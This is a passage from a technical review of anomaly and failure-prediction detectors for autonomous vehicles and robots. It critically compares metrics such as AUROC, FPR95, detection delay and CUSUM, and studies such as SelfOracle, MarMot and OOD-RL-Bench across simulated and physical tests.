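Object-level scores give the crate and each brick equal weight. Shoeb and colleagues describe the usual method, which treats each connected group of anomalous pixels as an object k and measures how well the detector's regions match it:

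sIoU(k) = |k ∩ P| / |(k ∪ P) \ A|.

P is the set of all predicted regions that touch the real object k, and A contains the pixels of all other real objects. Object k counts as found if its sIoU exceeds a threshold τ. A predicted region counts as a false positive if the share of its pixels that lie on real objects is τ or less. The tester then computes F1 from these counts and averages it over several values of τ.

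If a predicted region covers 60 of a brick's 100 pixels and 60 pixels of the road beside it, sIoU is 60/160, or 0.375. The brick counts as found at τ = 0.25 but not at τ = 0.5, although a car would probably brake in either case.

The two kinds of score can favour different detectors. Shoeb and colleagues compared published results on 1,043 LostAndFound images without objects from known classes. The detectors included PixOOD; LR, which scores whole segments of the image; and UEM, which uses a separate module to recognise unknown objects.

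| Detector | Average precision (pixels) | FPR95 (pixels) | Mean F1 (objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | **85.1%** | 4.5% | 44.4% |
| LR | 83.7% | 100% | **72.6%** |
| UEM | 81.0% | **1.5%** | 46.5% |

PixOOD and UEM led all 16 detectors on the two pixel metrics, while LR led on objects. LR's FPR95 of 100% probably comes from objects that it missed. It relies on a segmentation model that outlines an object only when given a prompt at that location. If the missed objects cover more than 5% of the anomalous pixels and have the lowest possible score, reaching 95% recall requires a threshold so low that every pixel is flagged. On RoadObstacle21, LR's FPR95 was just 0.2%.

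Object scores also hide some errors. The benchmark discards predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels, about seven by seven. As Shoeb and colleagues point out, this can remove correct detections of small debris, and it also means that detectors aren't penalised for scattering tiny false positives over the road.

Restricting either kind of score to the road area also hides errors elsewhere in the frame. When de Martino and colleagues scored the whole frame, PixOOD's FPR95 rose from 2% to 70%, and its average precision collapsed, as described earlier. The ranking of the two versions they tested also changed. The DINOv2 version was better on the road, but the newer DINOv3 version was slightly better on the whole frame, although neither would be usable there.

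An object score for still images also counts the same obstacle again in every frame, so it doesn't show how far away the obstacle was when the detector first found it. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) adds scores for whole videos. In its tests, methods that used several frames produced far fewer false-positive pixels, but single-image methods were still strongly competitive on object scores.

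### Warning time and detection delay

Two measures of time matter for a moving vehicle. Detection delay is the time from the start of the anomaly to the first alarm after it. Warning time is the time from the alarm to the driving failure that would follow if nothing changed. If the alarm sounds eight seconds after fog sets in and 12 seconds before the car would leave the road, the detection delay is eight seconds and the warning time is 12.

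A short detection delay does not guarantee enough warning. At a constant 50 km/h, a car covers its 14-metre braking distance in one second. If a pedestrian steps out 0.8 seconds before impact, even an immediate alarm comes too late to stop the car, but if a sensor is failing slowly, a delay of a minute may be harmless. Warning time is therefore more closely related to safety, but the tester can measure it only if the recording or simulation includes a failure. Delay is easier to measure with artificial anomalies because the tester only needs to know when the anomaly started.

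A mean delay also depends on how the tester treats anomalies the detector never catches. Leaving them out favours a detector that catches only the obvious ones.

Researchers in change detection use a stricter measure, the worst-case average detection delay. For each starting time of the anomaly and each history of scores before it, they average the delay over the random variation that follows, then take the largest of these averages. This protects against a test in which the delay is short because the detector was already close to an alarm when the anomaly started. But the worst case covers only timing and history, so a subtler anomaly could take much longer to detect.

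The counterpart for false alarms is the mean time to false alarm, the average time until the first alarm when nothing is wrong. At ten steps a second, a mean of 36,000 steps is one hour. Many drives will have a false alarm sooner than that. If false alarms occur at random, 63% of one-hour drives will have at least one.

Raising the alarm threshold lengthens both the detection delay and the time to false alarm, so a short delay is impressive only if the time to false alarm is long.

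### The cumulative-sum test

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test looks for the moment at which a stream of numbers starts to follow a different distribution. It updates a running sum at every step:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln[g(eₜ) / f(eₜ)]), with S₀ = 0,

where eₜ is the newest number, f its probability density in nominal conditions and g its density after the change. The alarm fires when S reaches a threshold b. A number that is more likely after the change raises the sum, while one that is more likely in nominal conditions lowers it. In nominal conditions the sum therefore keeps falling back to zero, and after a change it climbs.

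Suppose the numbers are a model's prediction errors, with a mean of 1 metre in nominal conditions and 2 metres after a change, and a standard deviation of 1 metre both times. If the errors are normally distributed, the amount added at each step is eₜ − 1.5. In this invented sequence, the change happens at step 5 and b is 4.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
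| Error (m) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Added | −0.3 | −0.7 | +0.2 | −0.6 | +0.6 | +1.1 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.4 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.3 |

The alarm fires at step 9, on the fifth error after the change. The errors at steps 3 and 7 are almost equal, so a threshold on single errors could hardly separate them, but by step 7 the sum has started to grow.

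In this test, S is like the logarithm of the gambler's capital in conformal detectors. The zero in the formula stops that capital from falling below the first stake during a long nominal drive.

If the errors are independent and both distributions are known, no other test has a shorter worst-case average delay for the same mean time to false alarm. Setting b to the logarithm of the desired mean time gives a delay of roughly

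b / D,

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far g differs from f. In the example D is 0.5. One false alarm an hour at ten steps a second requires a b of about 10.5, so the delay is about 21 steps, or two seconds. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about five steps. Errors from consecutive moments in traffic are not independent, though, so a real monitor should expect to do worse.

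### Change-point tests on trajectory forecasts

Trajectory-prediction software forecasts where the vehicles and people around a car will be over the next few seconds. Once their actual positions are known, a monitor can compute the forecast's error, for example the average distance between the predicted and actual positions.

*Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) applied CUSUM tests to these errors. It used two prediction models, GRIP++ and FQA, and three datasets of real traffic: NGSIM from US highways, and ApolloScape and nuScenes from cities. The researchers slightly altered the recorded path of a neighbouring vehicle to create a change at a known time. On ApolloScape, this raised the average error of GRIP++ from 1.7 to 4.2 metres.

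They then set each test's threshold to give the same mean time to false alarm and measured the worst-case average delay over 10,000 runs.

| Test on ApolloScape | Delay in steps |
|---|---|
| CUSUM, both distributions known | 3 |
| CUSUM, only mean and variance known after the change | 5 |
| CUSUM, only mean and variance known before and after | 8 |
| Z-score | 15 |
| Chi-square | 50 |

The z-score is a weak competitor because it compares each error with a moving average, which soon includes the changed errors.

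A single nominal distribution describes ordinary traffic poorly. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that errors on the same three datasets switch between a low and a high level even when nothing is wrong. Between 6% and 42% of the errors were at the high level, depending on the dataset and model. Their version of CUSUM estimates the current level at each step and keeps a separate sum and threshold for each level.

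In simulated sequences where the level tended to persist, this cut the delay from 18.7 to 11.2 steps. Where the level never switched, the delay fell only from 12.3 to 11.8 steps. The improved test's mean time to false alarm in the first case was about 2,200 steps, or under four minutes at ten steps a second.

Another of their experiments varied how much information the test had about the change. The detection delay grew from 8.2 steps with full information to 12.4 with none, while the false-alarm rate stayed near 0.035. If that is a rate per step, as their definition implies, a false alarm occurs about every 29 steps, which makes a delay of eight steps much less impressive.

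The same study shows what AUROC can hide. With GRIP++, the new test had an AUROC of 0.93 but an AUPRC of only 0.11, so most alarms would be false at most thresholds. That AUPRC was still twice that of ordinary CUSUM and well above chance. A baseline with a chance-level AUROC had an AUPRC of 0.008, which suggests that anomalies made up about 1% of the data.

A year later, *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) presented Guo and Su's newer test, DC-MMD, which doesn't require knowledge of the distribution after the change. It collects pairs of consecutive errors in blocks of 50 steps, measures how far each block's distribution is from the nominal one, and adds the excess over a fixed allowance to a cumulative sum. Using pairs lets it detect a change in how the error level switches, even if the levels themselves stay the same.

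| Dataset | AUROC, 2025 test | AUROC, DC-MMD | FPR95, 2025 test | FPR95, DC-MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM | 0.88 | 0.93 | 36% | 24% |
| nuScenes | 0.82 | 0.89 | 43% | 31% |
| ApolloScape | 0.77 | 0.84 | 51% | 39% |

DC-MMD was better on every dataset, and it reduced the delay by 15% to 35% at a similar mean time to false alarm. An FPR95 of 24% is still far too high for a vehicle that stops at every alarm, because it would produce more than 8,600 false-alarm frames in the hour with 36 anomalous frames.

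The delays are hard to interpret. In one comparison, DC-MMD took 17.5 steps and the 2025 test took 26.9, at a mean time to false alarm of "≈ 2" with no unit. If this is a base-10 logarithm, like the values in the 2025 study, the mean time is only about 100 steps. The published rule can also raise an alarm only once every 50 steps, so its worst-case delay should be close to 50 steps or more. The experiments may have used a sliding window instead, which the paper mentions only in connection with computing cost.

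All three studies share two limits. First, the researchers created every change by altering recorded paths, by half a metre on average in the 2026 study, so the results may not carry over to hazards that arise naturally. Second, a monitor has to wait for the forecast period to pass before it can compute an error. The nuScenes forecasts in the 2024 study cover 12 frames, or six seconds at that dataset's usual two labelled frames a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 80 metres. The reported delays count steps in the sequence of errors and don't appear to include this wait, although a monitor could shorten it by checking only the first part of each forecast.

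### AUROC, false alarms and delay in OOD-RL-Bench

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) measured ranking, false positives and delay for the same detectors. The benchmark tests agents trained by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with rewards. Its demonstration uses LunarLander, a simple simulated spacecraft, so its numbers can't be used to predict how the detectors would perform on a ground vehicle.

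The team applied nine kinds of anomaly, including sensor noise, a stuck engine control and a gradual change in how the craft moves. They ran 20 test episodes for each anomaly. Each episode lasted 500 steps, and the anomaly began at step 166. If a detector never raised an alarm, its delay counted as 334 steps, the rest of the episode. The table shows averages for five of the eight detectors.

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 | Delay in steps |
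|---|---|---|---|
| Transition model | **0.874** | **37.8%** | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 38.4% | **49.2** |
| Density estimate | 0.730 | 60.9% | 163.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74.3% | 108.9 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 80.6% | 145.5 |

The transition model is an ensemble of networks that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Of the eight detectors, it had the best AUROC and the lowest FPR95 but the longest delay. The detector based on time-series features, such as the mean and slope of each signal over a short window, was nearly as good on AUROC and FPR95 and more than five times as fast.

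In one anomaly, the simulator exaggerated the craft's movement only when the main engine fired, and a different detector did best on each metric. The transition model had the best AUROC (0.636), time-series features had the lowest FPR95 (76%), and CUSUM had the shortest delay (146 steps). None of these results is good. CUSUM's AUROC was 0.470, slightly worse than chance, so its early alarms were probably false alarms that happened to fall after the anomaly began.

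Much of the transition model's delay comes from its threshold, which was the highest score on a held-out set of nominal data. Most of the other detectors used a high percentile of their nominal scores, which is easier to exceed. The differences in the delay column therefore reflect thresholds as well as detectors. A fairer comparison would set the thresholds so that every detector had the same mean time to false alarm, as Guo, Banerjee and colleagues did.

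The theory behind CUSUM requires a suitable stream of numbers and the right distributions, but the benchmark's version just adds up how far one signal exceeds its nominal average. Its poor result therefore does not contradict the theory. It was not the best method even on gradual drift, the anomaly it should have suited best.

Mittag and colleagues also found that AUROC can mislead when the anomaly always starts at the same point in a recording. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge, had an AUROC of 0.901 when they compared scores after the anomaly began with scores before it. On episodes with no anomaly, comparing late steps with early ones still gave 0.812, because the detector's score rose towards the end of a normal flight. When they compared anomalous steps with the same steps of normal flights, its AUROC fell to 0.539. A corridor robot's detector could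 get a similarly inflated AUROC if testers always placed the obstacles near the end of an evening patrol, when the light was fading.

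## Which detectors win in comparisons, and does the ranking hold on a physical vehicle?

No detector has come first in every published comparison. In the Udacity driving simulator, SelfOracle's best autoencoder caught every failure in bad weather, while MarMot's best check caught about half. On a small physical rover, the same type of autoencoder caught about one in ten failures under image filters, while MarMot caught between a third and two-thirds. But the ranking also changed between two studies that used largely the same simulator recordings, so the move to a physical vehicle is only one possible reason for the reversal.

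### What a fair comparison needs

A new detector should first beat a trivial baseline, such as alarms at random moments or a score based on the car's speed. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani and Hogale (2026) trained a classifier on the internal features of VAD, a network that plans a car's path, to predict when the plan's average error would be high. It reached an AUROC of 0.868, but a classifier that used only the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924. Adding the internal features to this simpler classifier brought no clear improvement. Without the comparison, 0.868 would have looked like good evidence that a monitor needs access to the network's internals.

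Developers should also tune every detector equally. If they try 90 versions of a new detector but run each competitor once with its published settings, the new detector has 90 chances to score well by luck. They should also set every detector's threshold using the same nominal drives, because a detector with a lower threshold will catch more failures even if its scores are no better.

Neural networks start from random weights, so developers should train each detector several times and report the spread of its results. They should also report computing time. Even an accurate detector can't keep up with ten images a second if it needs 0.2 seconds for each.

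### SelfOracle and DeepRoad in simulated weather

In 2019, Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle in a modified Udacity simulator. They ran 72 simulations of two laps each, one for every combination of three steering networks, three tracks and eight conditions. One condition matched the training data. The other seven were a day-night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and each of those three kinds of weather combined with the day-night cycle. They counted a collision or leaving the road as a failure.

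SelfOracle's variational autoencoder predicted 405 of 526 failures (77%). A failure counted as predicted if the detector raised an alarm in a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the failure.

The paper's introduction pairs the 77% with a false-alarm rate of 1% in nominal driving, but the detailed results don't support that combination.

| Intended false-alarm rate | Failures caught | False alarms in nominal conditions | False alarms in altered conditions |
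|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% |

The 1% false-alarm rate appears to be the target for the stricter threshold, at which SelfOracle caught only 56% of failures. The rate is about 11% in the comparison with other detectors because that comparison counts false alarms during rain, snow, fog or darkness. Many of these alarms came when conditions really were unusual but the car stayed on the road.

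The alarm was on more of the time than the 11.9% false-alarm rate suggests, because the team left out any further false alarms that directly followed one, on the grounds that the car would already be responding. One version of SelfOracle raised no false alarms at the stricter threshold, so its results include all 16,242 failure-free windows. The variational autoencoder's results at the 5% threshold include only 8,649, of which 7,622 had no alarm. If the missing windows are all repeated false alarms, the alarm was on in about 53% of failure-free windows. Random alarms that were on for the same share of the time would have caught about 53% of failures, which makes the autoencoder's 77% much less impressive.

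SelfOracle's AUPRC fell only slightly when the team required the alarm six seconds before the failure instead of just before it. The team suspects this is partly because the weather on the tracks was always fairly bad. An early alarm may therefore have been a response to the weather rather than to the bend where the car later left the road.

The baseline was DeepRoad, which uses a pretrained image classifier to extract an image's features and measures how far they lie from those of the training images. At the 5% threshold, it caught 33% of failures, with false alarms in 9.7% of the windows that counted. By the calculation above, its alarm was on in 28% of failure-free windows, so it did little better than random alarms.

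This was not an entirely fair test of DeepRoad. Its developers had not released their code, so the SelfOracle team wrote their own version. They gave it 3,000 reference images, five times as many as the original used but a small fraction of the roughly 125,000 they had collected for training. DeepRoad was too slow and needed too much memory to use them all, which also counts against running it in a car. The study also had no trivial baseline. Night, fog and snow all change an image's brightness or contrast, so a score based on average brightness might have done well.

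The team's choice of thresholds affected the results as much as its choice of detector. One version of SelfOracle, which predicts each image from the previous ones, had an AUROC of 0.915, almost the same as the variational autoencoder's 0.924, but caught only 10% of failures. It also raised no false alarms in nominal driving, where the intended rate was 5%, so its threshold was probably much too high.

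### Ensembles against SelfOracle and ThirdEye

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* tested SelfOracle again in 2024, together with ThirdEye, ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. The researchers used existing Udacity simulator recordings with 265 failures, which came from drives in extreme weather, drives in moderate weather, and drives in sunshine with a faulty steering network.

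Their main metric was F3, a version of F1 that gives recall more weight:

F3 = 10PR / (9P + R),

where P is precision and R is recall. The table averages results for alarms one, two and three seconds before the failure.

| Detector | F3, extreme weather | F3, moderate weather | F3, faulty networks | Precision, all | Recall, all | F3, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | **100** | **90** | **93** | **96%** | **94%** | **94** |
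| Ensemble of 5 | 87 | 89 | **93** | 78% | **94%** | 90 |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 71 | 67 | 90 | 37% | 92% | 76 |
| SelfOracle | 92 | 76 | 57 | 60% | 79% | 75 |
| ThirdEye | 66 | 47 | 84 | 24% | 88% | 66 |

SelfOracle did well in extreme weather, where it beat the ensemble of five, but poorly on faulty networks. One would expect this from a detector that only checks whether images resemble its training images. ThirdEye, which examines the steering network's internals, showed the opposite pattern.

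The choice of F3 affects the ranking in the middle of the table. Dropout and SelfOracle look equal on F3, but F1 calculated from their average precision and recall is 0.53 for dropout and 0.68 for SelfOracle. Ensembles lead on both metrics.

The researchers tuned some detectors more than others. They tried 63 combinations of dropout rate and number of passes and built 30 ensembles, but ran SelfOracle and ThirdEye only in their best published versions. They also set each detector's threshold to the value that gave the best F3 on the test failures, and a designer could not know that value in advance. These choices may explain dropout's one-point lead over SelfOracle, which was not statistically significant. They are less likely to explain the ensembles' lead, because the ensembles did well at every threshold the researchers tried.

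When the alarm had to come three seconds before the failure instead of one, F3 fell from 100 to 84 for the ensemble of 50, and from 89 to 61 for SelfOracle. At the simulator's 30 mph, a car covers about 40 metres in three seconds.

On a desktop processor, the ensemble of five took 2.5 milliseconds per image, SelfOracle took 12.8, and dropout with 32 passes took 13.6. ThirdEye took about 105 times as long as an ensemble. SelfOracle used 27.6 GB of memory, which is surprising for an autoencoder and may be due to its implementation. The largest ensemble used 1.4 GB for all 50 networks.

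### A 2026 comparison with simple safety rules

Neither study compared SelfOracle with the simple rules that engineers already use to avoid collisions. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) made that comparison using Apollo, Baidu's complete driving software, in the CARLA simulator. One rule was time to collision, the gap to another vehicle divided by the closing speed. The other was Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which calculates safe distances from the vehicles' motion. The paper's own detector, FusionMonitor, learns to predict collisions from the outputs of Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control software.

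The detectors were tested on a highway where other cars cut in, and at a junction without traffic signals for the turning cars. They had to flag every frame in the three seconds before a collision. All thresholds were set to target false alarms on 5% of safe frames.

| Detector | Recall, highway | Recall, junction | AUROC, highway | AUROC, junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 23% | 22% | 0.71 | 0.66 |
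| RSS | 32% | 27% | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| SelfOracle | 31% | 53% | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| FusionMonitor | **47%** | **76%** | **0.87** | **0.97** |

On the highway, SelfOracle caught no more than a rule that needs no training. Its better result at the junction is puzzling, because an autoencoder has no information about whether two cars will collide. This may be because the collisions happened in the same part of the junction, and images from there were harder to reconstruct. A baseline that used only the car's position would test this.

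FusionMonitor had an advantage over SelfOracle because its training data included collisions, while SelfOracle is designed to learn from normal driving alone. With a stricter target of 1% false alarms, FusionMonitor's average recall on the highway was 17.6%, compared with 10.8% for RSS. But the standard deviation over three training runs was 9 points, so a single run could easily have put RSS ahead.

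The ranking also changed with the number of consecutive alarm frames required. With one frame, SelfOracle detected 97% of the highway collisions and FusionMonitor detected 81%. With ten, SelfOracle detected 12% and FusionMonitor detected 35%.

SelfOracle's 97% is close to what random alarms would achieve. Each collision had about 59 frames in which an alarm would count. If a detector flagged 5% of frames at random, the probability of at least one alarm among them would be

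1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 95%.

### How MarMot checks the steering

MarMot, which Ayerdi and colleagues published in 2023 and revised in 2024, needs no training of its own. It changes the camera image in a way that should have a known effect on the steering, then checks whether the steering network responds as expected.

Its most successful check uses the mirrored image, for which the steering should reverse. If s is the steering command for the original image and s′ the command for the mirrored one, the anomaly score is

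u = |−s − s′|.

Suppose the corridor robot steers 12° to the right, written as +12°. For the mirrored image, the network should return −12°. If it returns −5° instead, the score is 7°. The vehicle never carries out the second command.

Four other checks darken the image, change its contrast, add noise or blur it slightly. These changes should not affect the steering, so the score is the difference between the steering commands for the original and altered images.

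The mirror check assumes that the camera points forward from the middle of the vehicle and that the task is symmetrical. Lane keeping is usually symmetrical, but overtaking isn't, since drivers normally do it on one side only. The check can also miss symmetrical errors. For example, if the corridor robot heads straight for a glass door whether it is given the original or the mirrored image, the score is zero.

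### MarMot on a rover and in a simulator

Ayerdi and colleagues tested MarMot on a LeoRover, a four-wheeled robot that travels at up to 0.4 m/s. Its steering network followed tracks marked with coloured tape on an indoor floor. They recorded drives on two circuits until the rover crossed the tape with both front wheels. The causes of these crossings were image filters, such as blur or artificial fog; changes to the surroundings, such as a covered line, a bright torch or an obstacle; and faulty steering networks.

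The table shows the share of failed drives in which each detector raised an alarm, on the first and second circuits.

| Detector | Image filters | Changed surroundings | Faulty networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MarMot, mirror check | **35%, 65%** | **44%, 56%** | **100%, 100%** |
| SelfOracle, variational | 9%, 10% | 10%, 10% | 0%, 0% |
| SelfOracle, convolutional | 17%, 27% | 18%, 11% | 12%, 9% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 31%, 37% | 11%, 11% | 53%, 33% |
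| Dropout, 16 passes | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 50%, 33% |

The mirror check had the highest recall in every column. Its false-alarm rate on normal laps was 0% on the first circuit and 10% on the second. The figures for changed surroundings come from only nine failed drives on each circuit, so one more detection would raise recall by 11 percentage points.

The comparison is less one-sided when measured by AUROC. For image filters on the second circuit, the ensemble scored 0.848 and the mirror check 0.776, so the ensemble's lower recall there may be due to its threshold.

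On the faulty networks, the mirror check caught all 30 failures on each circuit, while the checks for brightness, noise and blur each caught 25. The five they missed may have come from networks that returned almost the same steering angle for every image. Darkening the image would barely change such a network's output. But a network that always steers 10° to the right will also do so for the mirrored image, instead of 10° to the left, so the mirror check gives a score of 20°.

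The time available before a failure probably also affected the results. The rover left the track about five to seven seconds after a filter came on, but drove for 20 to 40 seconds with a faulty network. All the detectors did much worse on filters when they had to raise the alarm one or two seconds before the failure. On faulty networks, MarMot's results barely changed even when it had to raise the alarm four seconds before.

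The same team also tested MarMot on recordings from the Udacity simulator, with 65 failures in bad weather and 180 with faulty networks.

| Detector | Recall, weather | AUROC, weather | Recall, faulty networks | AUROC, faulty networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarMot, mirror check | 54% | 0.753 | 43% | 0.544 |
| MarMot, contrast check | 17% | 0.522 | **88%** | **0.938** |
| SelfOracle, variational | **100%** | **0.900** | 79% | 0.884 |
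| SelfOracle, convolutional | 18% | 0.465 | 48% | 0.699 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 26% | 0.732 | 22% | 0.419 |
| Dropout, 16 passes | 17% | 0.517 | 46% | 0.608 |

In the simulator, the variational autoencoder was clearly the best detector in bad weather, but it raised false alarms in 17% of the nominal tests. On the rover, its AUROC for image filters was only 0.256 on the first circuit and 0.522 on the second. The convolutional version did better than the variational one on the rover but much worse in the simulator.

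MarMot's best check also changed, from the mirror check on the rover to the contrast check for failures from faulty networks in the simulator. A developer who had chosen the mirror check based on the rover results would have caught 43% of those simulator failures, fewer than with SelfOracle. MarMot ranked first on them only because of the contrast check. Its best check was picked from five after the test, which gave MarMot more chances to rank first than an ensemble had.

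The ensemble of ten networks caught a far smaller share of failures in the MarMot tests than in the 2024 study, even though the recordings for moderate weather and faulty networks came from the same collection. It caught 92% of failures in moderate weather and 95% with faulty networks in the 2024 study, but only 26% and 22% in the MarMot tests.

Different thresholds may explain part of this gap but not all of it, since the ensemble's AUROC was also low. How the teams trained their ensembles probably matters too. For each faulty steering network, Ayerdi and colleagues trained ten networks with the same kind of fault. The 2024 researchers kept only networks that could drive without failing, and they appear to have used these to score the faulty network's drives. Networks with a similar fault may agree on a bad command, while sound ones may disagree once the faulty network has steered the car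 to an unfamiliar position.

### MarMot's computing cost and false alarms

The mirror check needs one extra run of the steering network per image, which fitted into the 0.1 seconds available on the rover. SelfOracle's simplest autoencoder took 0.011 seconds. The ensemble took slightly more than 0.1 seconds and dropout took 0.175, so neither could keep up with the camera. An ensemble of five had been faster than SelfOracle on the 2024 study's desktop processor, which could run the networks in parallel. Speed rankings therefore depend on the computer as well as the detector.

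MarMot's noise check also took too long, at 0.169 seconds. The team think this is because of how they programmed it.

Ayerdi and colleagues counted false alarms on harmless anomalies by using milder filters, smaller changes to the surroundings and less faulty networks. The rover completed its lap every time, so any alarm was unnecessary.

| Detector | Image filters | Changed surroundings | Faulty networks |
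|---|---|---|---|
| MarMot, mirror check | 50%, 8% | 22%, 44% | 53%, 23% |
| SelfOracle, variational | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| SelfOracle, convolutional | 8%, 6% | 16%, 20% | 1%, 16% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 43%, 13% |
| Dropout, 16 passes | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

On the first circuit, the mirror check raised an alarm in half of the laps with a mild filter but in only 35% of the drives where a stronger filter made the rover fail. At that threshold, an alarm was no evidence that the rover was about to leave the track. The difference may be partly because the harmless drives lasted a full lap, giving the detector more time to raise an alarm.

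For faulty networks, by contrast, the mirror check's scores perfectly separated the failed drives from the harmless ones (AUROC 1.00 on both circuits). A higher threshold could therefore have removed those false alarms without missing any failures. But to find that threshold, a designer would need recordings of faulty networks or would have to guess how far above the nominal scores to set it.

### Why this was not a transfer test

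It is tempting to conclude from these results that SelfOracle works in simulation and fails on physical vehicles. But a transfer test would build the detector in one environment and use it in the other. Ayerdi and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for the simulator and the rover, and several other things changed at the same time:

| | Udacity simulator | LeoRover |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Simulated car | Small wheeled robot |
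| Steering network | NVIDIA's DAVE-2 | Design from the rover's manufacturer |
| Training images | About 32,000 from one simulated track | About 13,000 from two taped tracks |
| External anomalies | Rain, fog, snow and a day-night cycle, present from the start | Filters that came on after 20 seconds, or physical changes |
| Nominal test images | Part of the training data | New drives on different circuits |

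The nominal images could be especially important. The autoencoder had already trained on the ones in the simulator test, so it was likely to reconstruct them better than images from a new drive, which would make bad weather easier to detect. On the rover, both the nominal and the anomalous images came from circuits that were not in the training data. The simulator's AUROC of 0.900 may therefore be too high, and the gap between the two tests may be smaller than it looks.

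The anomalies may also have favoured different autoencoders. Ayerdi and colleagues judged the simulated weather to be subtler than the rover's filters and physical changes, so the rover's poor results can't simply be due to weaker anomalies. A controlled test would apply the same filters at the same strengths to both vehicles, with new nominal drives for each.

### Did the length of the recordings lower the rover's scores?

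An AUROC of 0.256 is well below chance, so the variational autoencoder usually gave nominal laps higher scores than failed drives. Recording length could be one reason, because the result in MarMot's tests depends on the highest score in a recording, which tends to be higher in longer recordings.

If a detector's scores were completely random and independent, the expected AUROC would be roughly

nₐ / (nₐ + nₙ),

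where nₐ is the number of images in a failed drive and nₙ the number in a nominal lap. The table applies this to the average lengths, which follow from the published numbers of images and recordings.

| Rover test | Images per failed drive | Images per nominal lap | AUROC from random scores | AUROC of the variational autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters, circuit 1 | 268 | 363 | 0.43 | 0.256 |
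| Filters, circuit 2 | 249 | 238 | 0.51 | 0.522 |
| Surroundings, circuit 1 | 138 | 363 | 0.28 | 0.315 |
| Surroundings, circuit 2 | 143 | 238 | 0.37 | 0.281 |

Length could therefore explain most of the low score for changed surroundings on the first circuit. But for filters on that circuit, length would lower AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.43, which is still far above 0.256.

The real effect could be larger, because scores probably depend on the rover's position. A nominal lap covers the whole circuit, but a failed drive may end before the rover reaches the bend with the highest nominal score. Some filters may also make images easier to rebuild, as patches of mist did in the indoor drone tests.

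None of this explains the autoencoder's poor result. On the second circuit, the filtered drives and nominal laps were almost equally long, and its AUROC was still close to chance. A better test would compare stretches of equal length from the same part of the circuit.

### What changes between simulated and physical driving

*Mind the Gap!* (2021) made a more controlled comparison of a simulated and a physical car, but it compared how the cars drove and failed, not how well detectors worked. The physical car was a 1:16-scale Donkey Car on an 11-metre indoor track. The researchers recreated the car, camera and track in a simulator, then trained three types of steering network separately for the simulated and physical cars. All six networks completed 50 laps without leaving the track.

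In normal driving, the two versions had statistically indistinguishable distributions of steering angles but followed different paths. The physical car made sharper and more frequent corrections, possibly because of noisier images and the delay between a command and the wheels' response. A test that compared only steering angles would have missed this difference.

Dropout uncertainty was also higher on the physical car than in the simulator for all three types of network, although the difference was negligible for one. A threshold set in the simulator could therefore cause extra false alarms on the physical car.

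The researchers then applied 19 image filters at five strengths to each type of network, which made 285 pairs of simulated and physical tests. They rated each failure by how early the car left the track and whether it could return. Severity was the same in 58% of pairs, worse on the physical car in 27%, and worse in the simulator in 15%. The car could not recover from 152 failures in the simulator and 191 on the physical car.

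This affects how testers evaluate a detector, because the same filtered image can be harmless in the simulator and cause a failure on the physical car. An alarm on that image would then be false in the simulator and correct on the car, even if the detector's score was the same both times.

The physical car did better than the simulated one in some tests of adversarial patterns, which the researchers had designed to push the steering to one side. The outcome was equally severe in 20 of 36 pairs and worse in the simulator in the other 16. Noise in real images may have disrupted the patterns.

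Simulation still helped predict where the physical car would fail. Of the 86 tests that passed in the simulator, the researchers selected the 42 with above-median dropout uncertainty. These included 21 of the 25 tests that failed on the physical car. Running only those 42 would have saved about 13 hours of physical testing but missed the other four failures, in which the car left the track and couldn't return.

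## How well do detectors cope with new weather, places and cameras?

In a new place, a detector can keep its recall high by raising an alarm on most frames. Suppose the corridor robot moves to a building with patterned carpet instead of plain tiles. Its detector still flags 95% of anomalous frames, but it also flags 60% of nominal ones. If 2% of frames are anomalous, only about 3% of the alarms are correct, and the robot stands still for most of the day.

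A new threshold solves this problem only in some cases. The table gives invented scores for a detector with a threshold of 0.6.

| Place | Typical nominal score | Typical anomalous score | Would a new threshold help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old building | 0.20 | 0.70 | Not needed |
| New building, all scores higher | 0.65 | 0.90 | Yes, at about 0.8 |
| New building, no difference left | 0.75 | 0.75 | No |

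AUROC can distinguish the last two rows only if the nominal and anomalous test frames both come from the new building. Many studies instead compare frames from the new place with nominal frames from the old one. That comparison would give a near-perfect AUROC for both rows, because the harmless carpet alone raises the anomaly score from 0.20 to 0.65 or more.

### Three kinds of change

The nominal scene can change, as with the carpet, or when snow covers a road or the vehicle moves to another country. An alarm about such a change is useful only if the driving model can't handle the new conditions.

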